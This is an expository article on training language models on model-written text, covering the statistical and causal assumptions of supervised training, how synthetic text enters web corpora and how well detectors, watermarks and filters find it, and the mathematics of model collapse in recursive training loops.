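# Training language models on model-generated text, and the assumption that training data are independent of the model

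## What supervised training assumes about its data

A language model is a computer program that, given the words so far, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities and appending it. Developers build such a model by collecting a large body of text, called a corpus, and adjusting the program's numerical parameters until its probabilities fit that corpus. People wrote nearly all of the text used to train the early large models, but chatbot output now circulates on the web, where developers gather much of their training text. Developers also use one model to generate training text for another.

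The standard theory of training assumes that the corpus is sampled from a source that existed before the model and is not affected by it. Model-written text violates these assumptions in more than one way, and how much this matters depends on how the theory uses them.

### Predicting the next word

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a correct answer. When a language model is trained on text, the correct answer is the word that comes next. The training program gives the model some words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. (Real systems use tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and almost zero for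 a probability close to one. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over a text, and training lowers it through many small changes to the model's parameters.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, work out what the loss measures. They assume that human writers have, in any given context, a true distribution *p* over the next word. If the model's distribution is *q*, the expected loss splits exactly into two sums:

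$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[\log\frac{1}{q(w)}\right]=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{p(w)}+\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The sum that contains only *p* is the entropy of the source. It measures how unpredictable the next word is even to someone who knows the writers' habits perfectly, since a writer can usually continue a sentence in several ways. The sum that contains both *p* and *q* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* matches *p*. Changing the model doesn't change the entropy, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence. The best model therefore gives every possible next word the same probability as the source does.

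If a language has only two words, "tea" and "coffee", and its speakers write "tea" 70% of the time regardless of what came before, its entropy is 0.881 bits per word. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per word. A model that overestimates "tea", giving it a probability of 0.9, has a higher loss of 1.103 bits, because its loss on each "coffee" is 3.3 bits. The loss falls to 0.881 bits only when the model gives "tea" a probability of exactly 0.7.

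Nobody knows *p* for real language, so nobody can determine the entropy and the divergence from a measured loss alone. Arora and Goyal give the example of a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero, and a model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of one bit, all of it divergence. Without a human reader to establish the entropy, researchers estimate it by extrapolating from the losses of existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, about 93% of that loss is unpredictability in the source, and training could remove only the other 7%.

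The "source" in this argument can be any writer, human or not, good or bad. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves more generally that a learner that minimises expected cross-entropy on a public collection of texts recovers the texts' next-word distribution, or the KL-closest distribution that its type of model can represent. Real training only approximates this, but the target is defined in the same way whoever wrote the texts.

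### Independent draws and an unaffected source

Textbooks usually justify training on a sample by assuming that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. People often use the term to include a separate causal assumption, that the model does not influence its training data.

The statistical assumption connects the loss that developers can measure to the loss they care about. A model might score well on its training text by memorising it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from a standard result that limits how misleading the training loss can be:

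$$L_{\text{true}}\le L_{\text{train}}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta P}}$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is a model's average loss on *m* training examples and $L_{\text{true}}$ is its expected loss on fresh ones. Δ is the range of possible losses, *P* is the weight assigned to the model before seeing the data, with simpler models given more weight, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a given model, quadrupling the number of examples halves the allowance for error. The result requires independent examples, and neighbouring words are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example.

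Other researchers have handled the dependence between words differently. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls the need for i.i.d. data a "severe theoretical weakness" for language, then treats each chunk of text the length of the model's context window as one independent data point. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) don't assume independence at all. Their bound compares the loss on each token with its expected value given all the preceding tokens. The resulting guarantee is loose. With typical numbers, it allows the true loss to exceed the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), when the training loss itself is around 2 nats. The gaps observed in practice are far smaller, so the dependence between words is more of a problem for the proofs than for the models.

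Lotfi and colleagues also note that independence depends on how one samples texts, not on what they contain. A developer could fill a corpus with the near-identical output of one chatbot, draw documents from it at random, and satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. The bound would then hold, and it would guarantee a low loss on more output from that chatbot.

Under the causal assumption, the model's predictions do not affect the source of its data. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents supervised learning as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For next-word prediction, one arrow runs from the context to the word the writer actually chose, and another runs from the context to the model's prediction. Arrows also run from the prediction and the actual word to the loss. No arrow runs from the prediction to the actual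 word, so the actual word is causally independent of the prediction. A second diagram adds this arrow for cases such as a stock-price forecast that traders see before the price forms.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, express the same condition algebraically, using a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. They write *D*(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which *D* is constant, a process "impervious to any model's predictions". If *D* is not constant, "the source" is undefined until the model in use is specified. The entropy in the decomposition above also changes with the model, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean a better copy.

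Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The entries of a Victorian diary depend heavily on one another, but no language model influenced them. A developer can also draw a perfectly random sample of what people write this year, even though last year's chatbot changed what they write. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that machine-learning practice typically uses the i.i.d. assumption to rule out such influence, such as when a system that recommends content changes its users' tastes.

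In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, janus writes that the text used to train language models already exists and is assumed to be causally independent of the model's decisions. Training is therefore consequence-blind, meaning it doesn't reward a prediction for its effects on later data. The assumption partly breaks down when models learn from text that models generated or influenced, and janus writes that it is "not clear" how this affects the goal of training, in theory or in practice. According to the post's closing note, GPT-4 wrote most of the text from a human's ideas, and a human chose among the drafts.

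### Where model text comes in

Model text can upset these assumptions at three points, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar case is a corpus that contains an older model's writing. Suppose that an imperfect model of the two-word language writes "tea" with probability 0.8 and produces half of the next corpus. People write the other half, using "tea" with probability 0.7. The probability of "tea" in the mixture is then 0.75, and the best successor learns that probability. Its loss on the new corpus is 0.811 bits, below the old floor of 0.881, because the mixture is more predictable than human writing. On human text alone, its loss is 0.891, slightly worse than the old floor. A developer who measures loss only on the new corpus would see an improvement and miss this decline.

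For that single training run, both assumptions can still hold. The corpus was complete before training began, so the new model cannot alter it, and the samples can be drawn independently. The mistake is believing that the source is human writing. Causal independence fails only when the series of models is treated as one learner, because its early output becomes its later training data. Over many generations, such errors can add up to model collapse, a progressive degradation of the models. The damage also depends on whether machine and human documents look different. If the context shows which kind a document is, the best successor predicts 0.8 in machine documents and 0.7 in human ones, and it has lost nothing. A developer who could recognise the machine documents could also delete them and get 0.7 back.

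Deleting model-generated text does not help when the model has changed how people write. If the older model's readers pick up its habit and now write "tea" 75% of the time themselves, a successor trained entirely on human text will still learn a probability of 0.75. That estimate correctly reflects how people now write, but a model caused the change, and the successor may change people's writing again.

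There is decent evidence that something like this happens with vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts screened for unscripted talk, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's sentence. They estimated how often speakers would have used "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, without ChatGPT's influence, based on words whose use had previously followed similar trends. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used "delve" about 44% more than estimated (confidence interval 22% to 63%). In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used randomly assigned synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". After a three-minute distraction, and with new pictures, participants used the chatbot's word 58%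 of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied a much smaller sample of podcast speech, 22 million words, and drew a more cautious conclusion. Use of the 20 AI-associated words they tracked rose moderately overall, but the rise in "delve" alone was not statistically significant, and they left open whether chatbots were the cause. The experiment by Yakura and colleagues makes a causal effect hard to dismiss, at least for single words over a few minutes. Neither study checked whether these words then entered a training corpus, though they easily could.

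People can also move away from a model's style. By the last six months of the podcast data, use of "delve" in science and technology had fallen to 15% below its estimated level, after the word had become widely known as a mark of chatbot prose. A model trained on text by writers who avoid the words its predecessor used most would learn to avoid them too. A model can also affect later training data much more directly. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the framework of Perdomo and colleagues to "self-evolving" language models, where each update can change the data for the next.

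The remaining case is correlation, which doesn't require influence. Two models that learned from much the same text by much the same methods will tend to write alike, although neither affects the other. In the causal diagram, the shared text and methods have arrows to both the prediction and the actual word, but there is still no arrow from the prediction to the word. If one of these models has to predict the other's writing, it is predicting something close to its own behaviour, and janus thought it "not at all clear" what a model that predicts itself should output.

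The difficulty is greatest in the two-word language when the writer is an exact copy of the model. Then *p* equals *q* by definition, and the divergence is zero whether the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. Any probability would be accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one the model should give. A stored corpus avoids this ambiguity because the sibling has already written its words and their frequencies are fixed. The ambiguity arises when a model extends what it learned from such a corpus to text that it is producing itself, which requires it to detect in some way that the text is its own. janus reported from experience that larger models often do. One commenter on the post was sceptical and asked for examples. Another said they had seen the same thing but could not share the outputs, and janus replied that measurements were under way.

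Researchers also disagree about how alike models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to many models and found that different model families often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports the effect across 23 models and 13 languages. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original test was too easy because it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Among pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas, 20% to 32% pass the original similarity threshold. The models' answers pass it two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but the re-evaluation does not settle whether this amounts to a hivemind.

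## How model-written text enters training data, and how well it can be identified

A developer who wants to limit model-written text in training data has to find it first. How hard that is depends on the text's source, because developers know which text they asked a model to write but usually don't know the origin of text from the web.

### Four routes into a corpus

Much of the web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies billions of public pages roughly once a month. Developers and researchers filter these copies into corpora such as FineWeb and Nemotron-CC. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a detector of model-written text on both corpora. The average score was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of four telltale phrases, including "rich tapestry"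 and "as a large language model". Some model-written text therefore gets through the filters, although the average detector score doesn't measure how much.

Filtering can keep an archived page out of a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, and one such page appeared in the released corpus. FineWeb's language filter had classified that page's gibberish as English with a confidence of 0.985.

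Developers also make synthetic text on purpose, for example by having a model rephrase web pages into tutorials and other structured documents. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a single combination of prompt and model produced 10.5 million of these documents. Developers can easily record the origin of this text. Nemotron-CC keeps its synthetic documents separate from its ordinary web pages, so Thomas and colleagues could leave out the synthetic ones.

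A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*). Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, point out that people can also use distillation at large scale to steal a model. Someone who does this knows where the text came from but has little reason to disclose it.

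The last route is logged conversations. Providers often update a deployed model using records of which answers its users preferred, as Roe and colleagues note. Because the model wrote those answers, its own output becomes material for its next update. This route breaks causal independence more directly than the other three, and cleaning up web pages does not prevent it.

### How much of the web is model-written

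Nearly all public measurements of model-written text cover the web. In the broadest, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that by the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited.

Other estimates range from 10% to 74%. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, used Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive. Two search-marketing firms have also published figures, Graphite in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and Ahrefs in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025).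 Ahrefs used a detector that it was about to release as a product.

| Source | Pages | Detector | Share with model text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 snapshot | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | 24% generated or edited |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages, July 2026 snapshot | Open Pangram | 10% of all pages; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
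| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3, on each page's longest paragraph | About 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles published January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% mostly AI in early 2026 |
| Law | 900,000 English pages first seen in April 2025, one per domain | Ahrefs' own | 2.5% entirely AI, 71.7% mixed |

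All of these figures are below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report forecast by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the pages. A crawl includes pages that predate chatbots, so Pew Research Center's figure rises from 10% to 35% when the count includes only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues also report 35%, but the two figures are not closely comparable. According to Pew's methodology page, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset. Pew's figure also covers everything published since late 2022, while Dolezal and colleagues' covers new pages in mid-2025.

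The researchers also count different things. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-written, whereas Law's 74% includes pages with only a little AI text. Law sorts the mixed pages into bands: 25.86% had 11–40% AI content, 20.50% had 41–70%, and 15.51% had 71–99%. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all pages or only of the mixed ones. Either way, the average page is roughly 26% to 34% AI, assuming that pages in each band average its midpoint and that the remaining mixed pages are 5% AI. Another Ahrefs study, *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, gives a similar average of 27% to 31% for pages in the top ten search positions, with a median below 20%.

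The gap between Pew and Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. For pages only in English, Visokay and colleagues' estimate is 32.8%, over three times Pew's, even though both used Open Pangram on snapshots taken about a month apart. Visokay and colleagues correct for detector errors and Pew doesn't. If a detector flags a share *r* of all pages, including a fraction *t* of the model-written ones and a fraction *f* of the human ones, the true share of model-written pages is

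$$a=\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

Pew's detector flagged 10% of pages in 2026 and about 1% before ChatGPT, so *r* is 0.10 and *f* is about 0.01. Visokay and colleagues put *t* at about 0.725 for fully AI-generated English text. The formula then gives 12.6%, still far below 32.8%. To reach 32.8%, Pew's version of the test would have to miss more than 70% of model-written pages. That is possible, since the two groups set different thresholds for a flag. They also prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it had fewer than 500 characters. It is unclear how much each difference contributes, so the English figure remains uncertain by about a factor of three.

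The trends look inconsistent too. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. A steady flow of new AI articles would keep raising the AI share of all pages, but wouldn't by itself make it rise faster. The acceleration may come from pages that Graphite doesn't sample. About 79% of the increase since 2021 came from the least-linked sites, which include many small businesses, local organisations and personal pages.

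### Why a share of pages is not a share of training tokens

If a corpus consists of a 300-word page written by a model and a 2,700-word page written by a person, half its pages but only 10% of its words are model-written. The gap widens when a survey counts partly model-written pages as entirely model-written.

Developers also filter and deduplicate web text, and may repeat sources they consider good, so their training data don't contain pages in the same proportions as the web. In August 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues, model text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most heavily linked tier of websites and on 27.5% in the least linked. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours well-known institutions will therefore collect a smaller share of model text than the web average. Many corpora also combine old crawls with new ones.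 FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, covers 2013 to 2025, and most of those years predate ChatGPT.

Other choices raise the share. A developer who adds millions of rephrased documents may end up with far more model-written text than one would estimate from any web survey. Only someone with access to the finished corpus can count its model-written tokens, and even they would need a detector for the web portion.

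### How detectors work, and where they fail

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and model-written text. Open Pangram, for instance, is a small Llama model that the company Pangram retrained for this purpose. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It runs a text through two similar language models and divides one model's loss on the actual words by its expected loss on words drawn from the other model's predictions. Model-written text tends to have a low ratio. The division is meant to correct for unusual topics, which raise the loss on both human and model-written text.

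Detectors can look nearly perfect in small tests. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they used only 20 machine-written and 20 human-written texts for each range of lengths. Graphite reports that each of its three detectors missed less than 2% of model-written articles, averaged across GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. No human had edited those articles.

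Detectors do worse on larger and more varied tests. On RAID, a benchmark with text from many different generators, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detected 72.0% of fully AI-generated English text and Binoculars 72.7%. On a benchmark of text in other languages, Open Pangram detected 36.3% and Binoculars 15.1%. Of essays that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%.

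Detector performance also depends on factors other than whether a person or a model wrote the text. In Dolezal and colleagues' tests, Binoculars flagged 61.6% of machine-written texts and 35% of human-written ones when the texts had 10 words or fewer. Wrapping the same machine-written text in a web page's HTML code lowered its detection rate by 11.4 percentage points. Pangram v3 detected none of the text from two of OpenAI's older models.

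False alarms matter just as much for cleaning a corpus. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark. They then ran it on real pages captured before 2022, almost all of which people must have written. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. A newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged just 2 of 20,100 such pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Much better detection is therefore possible, at least on text this old. But Pangram charges by the word, so the researchers could afford to check only a sample, and a corpus developer would have to pay for billions of pages or use a cheaper detector.

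A developer might not need a verdict on each document, because errors on individual documents could average out over a large batch. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, try this approach. They measure how varied a batch's vocabulary is, how quickly its rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models differ in their loss on each document. They put the three measurements in a vector *f* and calculate its distance from the average μ for clean human text:

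$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how much the measurements normally vary and how much they vary together, so the score doesn't count the same deviation twice. A batch is suspect if its score exceeds a threshold.

The tests so far are tiny. With 12 human and 12 machine documents for each generator, the score ranked a random machine document above a random human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the generator. Another test used human sentences mixed with repetitive hand-written templates. Vocabulary variety alone tracked the amount of contamination slightly better than the combined score did (rank correlation 0.969 against 0.930). Such templates are easy to spot by vocabulary, so this doesn't show which measure would work better on fluent text.

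A threshold set by a simple method to flag 5% of clean text instead flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples, most of which were generated from templates. Using a separate set of clean documents to choose the threshold brought the rate down to between 4% and 7% in every domain.

Myakala and colleagues also tried deleting suspicious text before training. They hid eight invented facts in a small contaminated corpus, removed the highest-scoring pieces first, and trained a model on the rest. The model recalled all or nearly all of the facts even with no deletion, which left little for the filter to improve. By the time 75% of the corpus was deleted, the filter was removing the facts too, and recall fell from 100% to 75% with one kind of contamination and from 88% to 63% with the other. The experiment doesn't establish any benefit from filtering.

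### Watermarks and cut-off dates

A watermark is added to text as the model generates it. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, with a new division at each position, and the generator slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 are in the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 150 is about seven standard deviations higher, which would almost never happen by chance.

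Watermarking avoids the worst problem with detectors, because human writing would match the secret pattern only by chance, even if it resembles a model's. But a watermark identifies only text from generators that apply it, and only people with the key can check for it. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Rewording weakens it, and short texts contain too few words for a reliable count. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easy to circumvent, and they had none to work with in their web sample.

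A developer can also keep only pages from before ChatGPT. The date on which an archive copied a page is good evidence, because nobody can edit the stored copy afterwards. Publication dates are weaker evidence, because most pages don't have one and an owner can rewrite an old article without changing its date. In Graphite's tests, detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT's release, and Graphite counts all of these as false alarms. But Graphite took the articles from a March 2026 crawl, so someone may have rewritten some of them with a model. Pangram 4 flagged only 0.01% of pages that Common Crawl had captured before 2022, though this comparison is rough because the detector versions and types of page differ.

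Using old text has its own drawback, because a corpus that stops in 2022 becomes a worse match for current writing every year. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models on a single year of web text each and tested them on other years. Compared with a model trained on the test year itself, the extra loss grew with the gap between the years, and it was larger when the training text was older than the test text. Model-written text can't be the main reason for this drift, since the web was already changing long before 2022.

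### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 35% of a corpus is model text. A filter catches 95% of it and wrongly removes 5% of the human text. In general, if *a* is the original share of model text, the share in what remains is

$$a'=\frac{a(1-t)}{a(1-t)+(1-a)(1-f)}$$

Here *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. Out of every 10,000 words, 175 model-written words and 6,175 human-written words remain after filtering, so 2.8% of the filtered corpus is model text. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of model text in English and wrongly removed 4.5% of human text. At those rates, 13.6% of the filtered corpus would be model text.

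A detector removes the human writing that looks most like a model's, so losing 5% of the human text this way changes the mix of styles, whereas losing a random 5% would be harmless. Suppose that 10% of human text is in a smooth, formal style, and that the filter removes 41% of it but only 1% of everything else. The overall loss is 5%, but the formal style falls from 10% of the human text to 6.2%. A model trained on the result would underestimate how often people write this way. The filter would also remove a larger share of the writing by people who have picked up chatbots' habits.

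A corpus filtered by a classifier trained on model output still depends on earlier models, even if the filter removes all model-written text. Those models' output helped determine what was deleted. Any model-written text that remains is unrepresentative, because it is the text the classifier was least able to distinguish from human writing.

On pages from before 2022, Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular websites, and Visokay and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to page templates more than to prose. Among pages containing English, it wrongly flagged 12.9% in the tier of sites that other sites link to most, against 9.0% in a middle tier. A filter based on it would therefore remove a larger share of human text from the most heavily linked sites than from the middle tier.

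Detectors also differ on which text resembles a model's. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, almost exactly the number expected if their errors were independent. A developer who deleted only the pages that both flagged would lose 0.3% of the human text. However, based on RAID's figures, both would flag only about 58% of the machine text, so a corpus that started with 35% model text would still contain about 19% after filtering.

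## What happens when each model trains only on its predecessor's text

Even a good filter leaves some model text in a corpus, and later models add more to the web. To study the effects of this repetition, researchers began with the extreme case, a replacement loop, in which each model after the first trains only on its predecessor's text. A developer trains the first model on human text, uses it to generate a new corpus of the same size, discards the human text and trains a second model on the generated corpus. The second model then generates the corpus for the third, and so on.

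No developer is known to train each general-purpose model only on its predecessor's text. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this loop unlikely in practice and treat it as a worst case. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, point out that a newly collected dataset would normally still contain the original human data. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, write that developers also clean their data, watermark their output and set policies on synthetic text, or carry on in "blissful ignorance". The loop is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen to commercial models, but it is useful for showing how errors build up when nothing corrects them.

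### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this build-up "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), a revised version of which appeared in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

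The 2024 version attributes collapse to three kinds of error. The most important comes from finite sampling. Any finite corpus misrepresents its source a little, and some rare items will be missing from it by chance. Each generation draws a new sample, which adds new errors of this kind.

Another error comes from the limits of the model class. Suppose the data form two separate humps and the model can represent only one bell curve. The best fit puts its peak between the humps, where there may be almost no data. More data would not remove this error, even if the supply were infinite. Without other sources of error, however, it arises only in the first generation, because each later model trains on data from a single bell curve, which it can fit exactly.

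The remaining error comes from imperfect training. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, or the developer may have chosen an objective that doesn't quite match the goal. This error can occur even with infinite data and a model that could represent the source perfectly.

These errors interact. A more flexible model can represent the source more accurately, but it can also fit the chance features of one sample more closely. If it mistakenly gives a high probability to something that never occurred in the human data, it will generate examples of it, and the next model will train on those examples with nothing to mark them as errors.

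### How a bell curve loses its width

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a single number, such as a person's height. Suppose that the human data follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A developer draws *n* values and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss on the sample. The fitted mean is the sample average $\bar x$, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it:

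$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar x)^2$$

This estimate is too small on average, because the sample average sits closer to the sampled values than the true mean does. The size of the shortfall follows from an identity:

$$\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2=\sum_{j}(x_j-\bar x)^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

The left side averages *n*σ². The last term averages σ², since the variance of a sample average is σ²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for the middle sum, and dividing by *n* gives (1 − 1/*n*)σ². Each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of its predecessor's variance on average, and after *m* generations

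$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_m^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, half the variance is gone after about 69 generations.

The mean also drifts as the variance shrinks. Each generation's mean differs slightly from the previous one, and nothing corrects the error. The expected squared drift of the mean equals the variance that the curve has lost. If a thousand developers ran the loop separately, each would end up with a single narrow spike in a different place, and together the spikes would be spread about as widely as the original data.

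Statisticians often correct the shrinkage by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. This keeps the average variance across loops constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a loop still goes to zero with probability one, because the errors multiply. A variance that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value, even though the two changes average to zero. With 100 samples and the correction, a typical loop loses half its variance in about 68 generations, while a few loops with inflated variances keep the average constant. Without the correction, the typical loop takes only about 34 generations.

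With the corrected estimate, the distance from the original curve also keeps growing. In the 2023 version, Shumailov and colleagues calculate that the expected squared distance rises by about 1.5σ²/*M* per generation when each generation has *M* samples, much like a random walk. The total stays finite only if *M* grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. They also ran the loop on a mixture of two bell curves, with a thousand samples per generation. By generation 50 the model matched the original shape poorly, and by generation 2,000 it had almost no variance left.

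A developer who released a new model every six months would take more than 34 years to reach generation 69. Real corpora are also much larger than 100 examples, and with a million samples per generation the average variance would take about 693,000 generations to halve. Finite sampling therefore matters only for content that is rare in the corpus.

### How rare phrases disappear

Suppose that a phrase makes up a fraction *p* of all phrases in a source. A sample of *N* independent phrases misses it with probability

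$$(1-p)^N$$

A phrase with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 phrases and a 0.7% chance of being absent from a sample of 50,000. A model that learns only by counting gives a missing phrase a probability of zero and never generates it, so no later model can learn it.

Phrases that survive one round face the same risk in the next. In a loop with 10,000 phrases per generation, a phrase that starts at 1 in 10,000 is absent from the tenth corpus about 84% of the time. In the loops where it survives, it is about six times as common on average, so its average frequency across all loops stays at 1 in 10,000.

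In a counting model, the corpus stops changing only when a single item remains, because every later corpus then repeats that item. Shumailov and colleagues show that a loop with a fixed sample size reaches this state with probability one, and that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency. If people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, then 70% of loops end with only "tea" and the rest with only "coffee". Xie and Hu still give this as the limit for a fully synthetic loop in their 2026 review.

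Seddik and colleagues worked out how fast this happens in a simple language model. Their model treats every context separately and estimates the next-word probabilities by counting which words followed that context in training. They measure diversity by the chance that two words drawn from the model in the same context differ. If $S_m$ is the expected chance that they agree in generation *m*, then

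$$1-S_m=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m(1-S_0)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples for that context. The factor is the same as for the bell curve. A counting model picks each output at random from its list of *n* training words. Two picks land on the same entry with probability 1/*n*, and so agree. Otherwise they are separate samples from the previous model, and they differ as often as any two samples from that model.

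In the "tea" and "coffee" example, two words drawn from the human source differ 42% of the time. With 100 examples per generation, this falls to 21% after 69 generations. Seddik and colleagues also prove that the expected number of generations until only one word remains grows at least roughly in proportion to *n*, the number of examples per generation, and at most roughly in proportion to *n*². For two words and 100 examples, the lower limit is 84 generations. Their simulations suggest that the expected number grows in proportion to *n*.

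For text, the loss of diversity therefore depends on how often each context occurs, and a huge corpus can still contain few examples of most long contexts. If a context has only ten examples per generation, half the diversity of its next word is lost in under seven generations. This result depends heavily on the assumption that contexts share nothing. A real language model uses what it learned from "a cup of hot" when it continues "a mug of hot", so its effective number of examples is larger than the count for either phrase.

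Training on samples from several recent models doesn't stop the decline. Seddik and colleagues simulated loops in which each generation trained on output from a fixed number of its latest predecessors. The models still ended up producing a single word, though it took more generations. The outcome is different when human text and all earlier output stay in the training data.

They also tested a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. They used a trained model instead of Shakespeare as the original source. Its successors had the same design, so they could in principle represent the source exactly, which reduced the error that comes from a model being unable to match its source. Over successive generations, the next-character probabilities still moved further from the first generation's, and the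 models overfitted more.

### Why real models can recover missing phrases

The claim that a missing phrase never returns holds only if the model can assign that phrase a probability of exactly zero. A neural language model normally gives every possible next word some positive probability. This has the same effect as smoothing, which moves a little probability from observed items to unobserved ones. If a corpus never contains "marmalade lighthouse", a model that knows both words can still produce the phrase occasionally. Other phrases can therefore return even after the corpus has been reduced to one endlessly repeated phrase.

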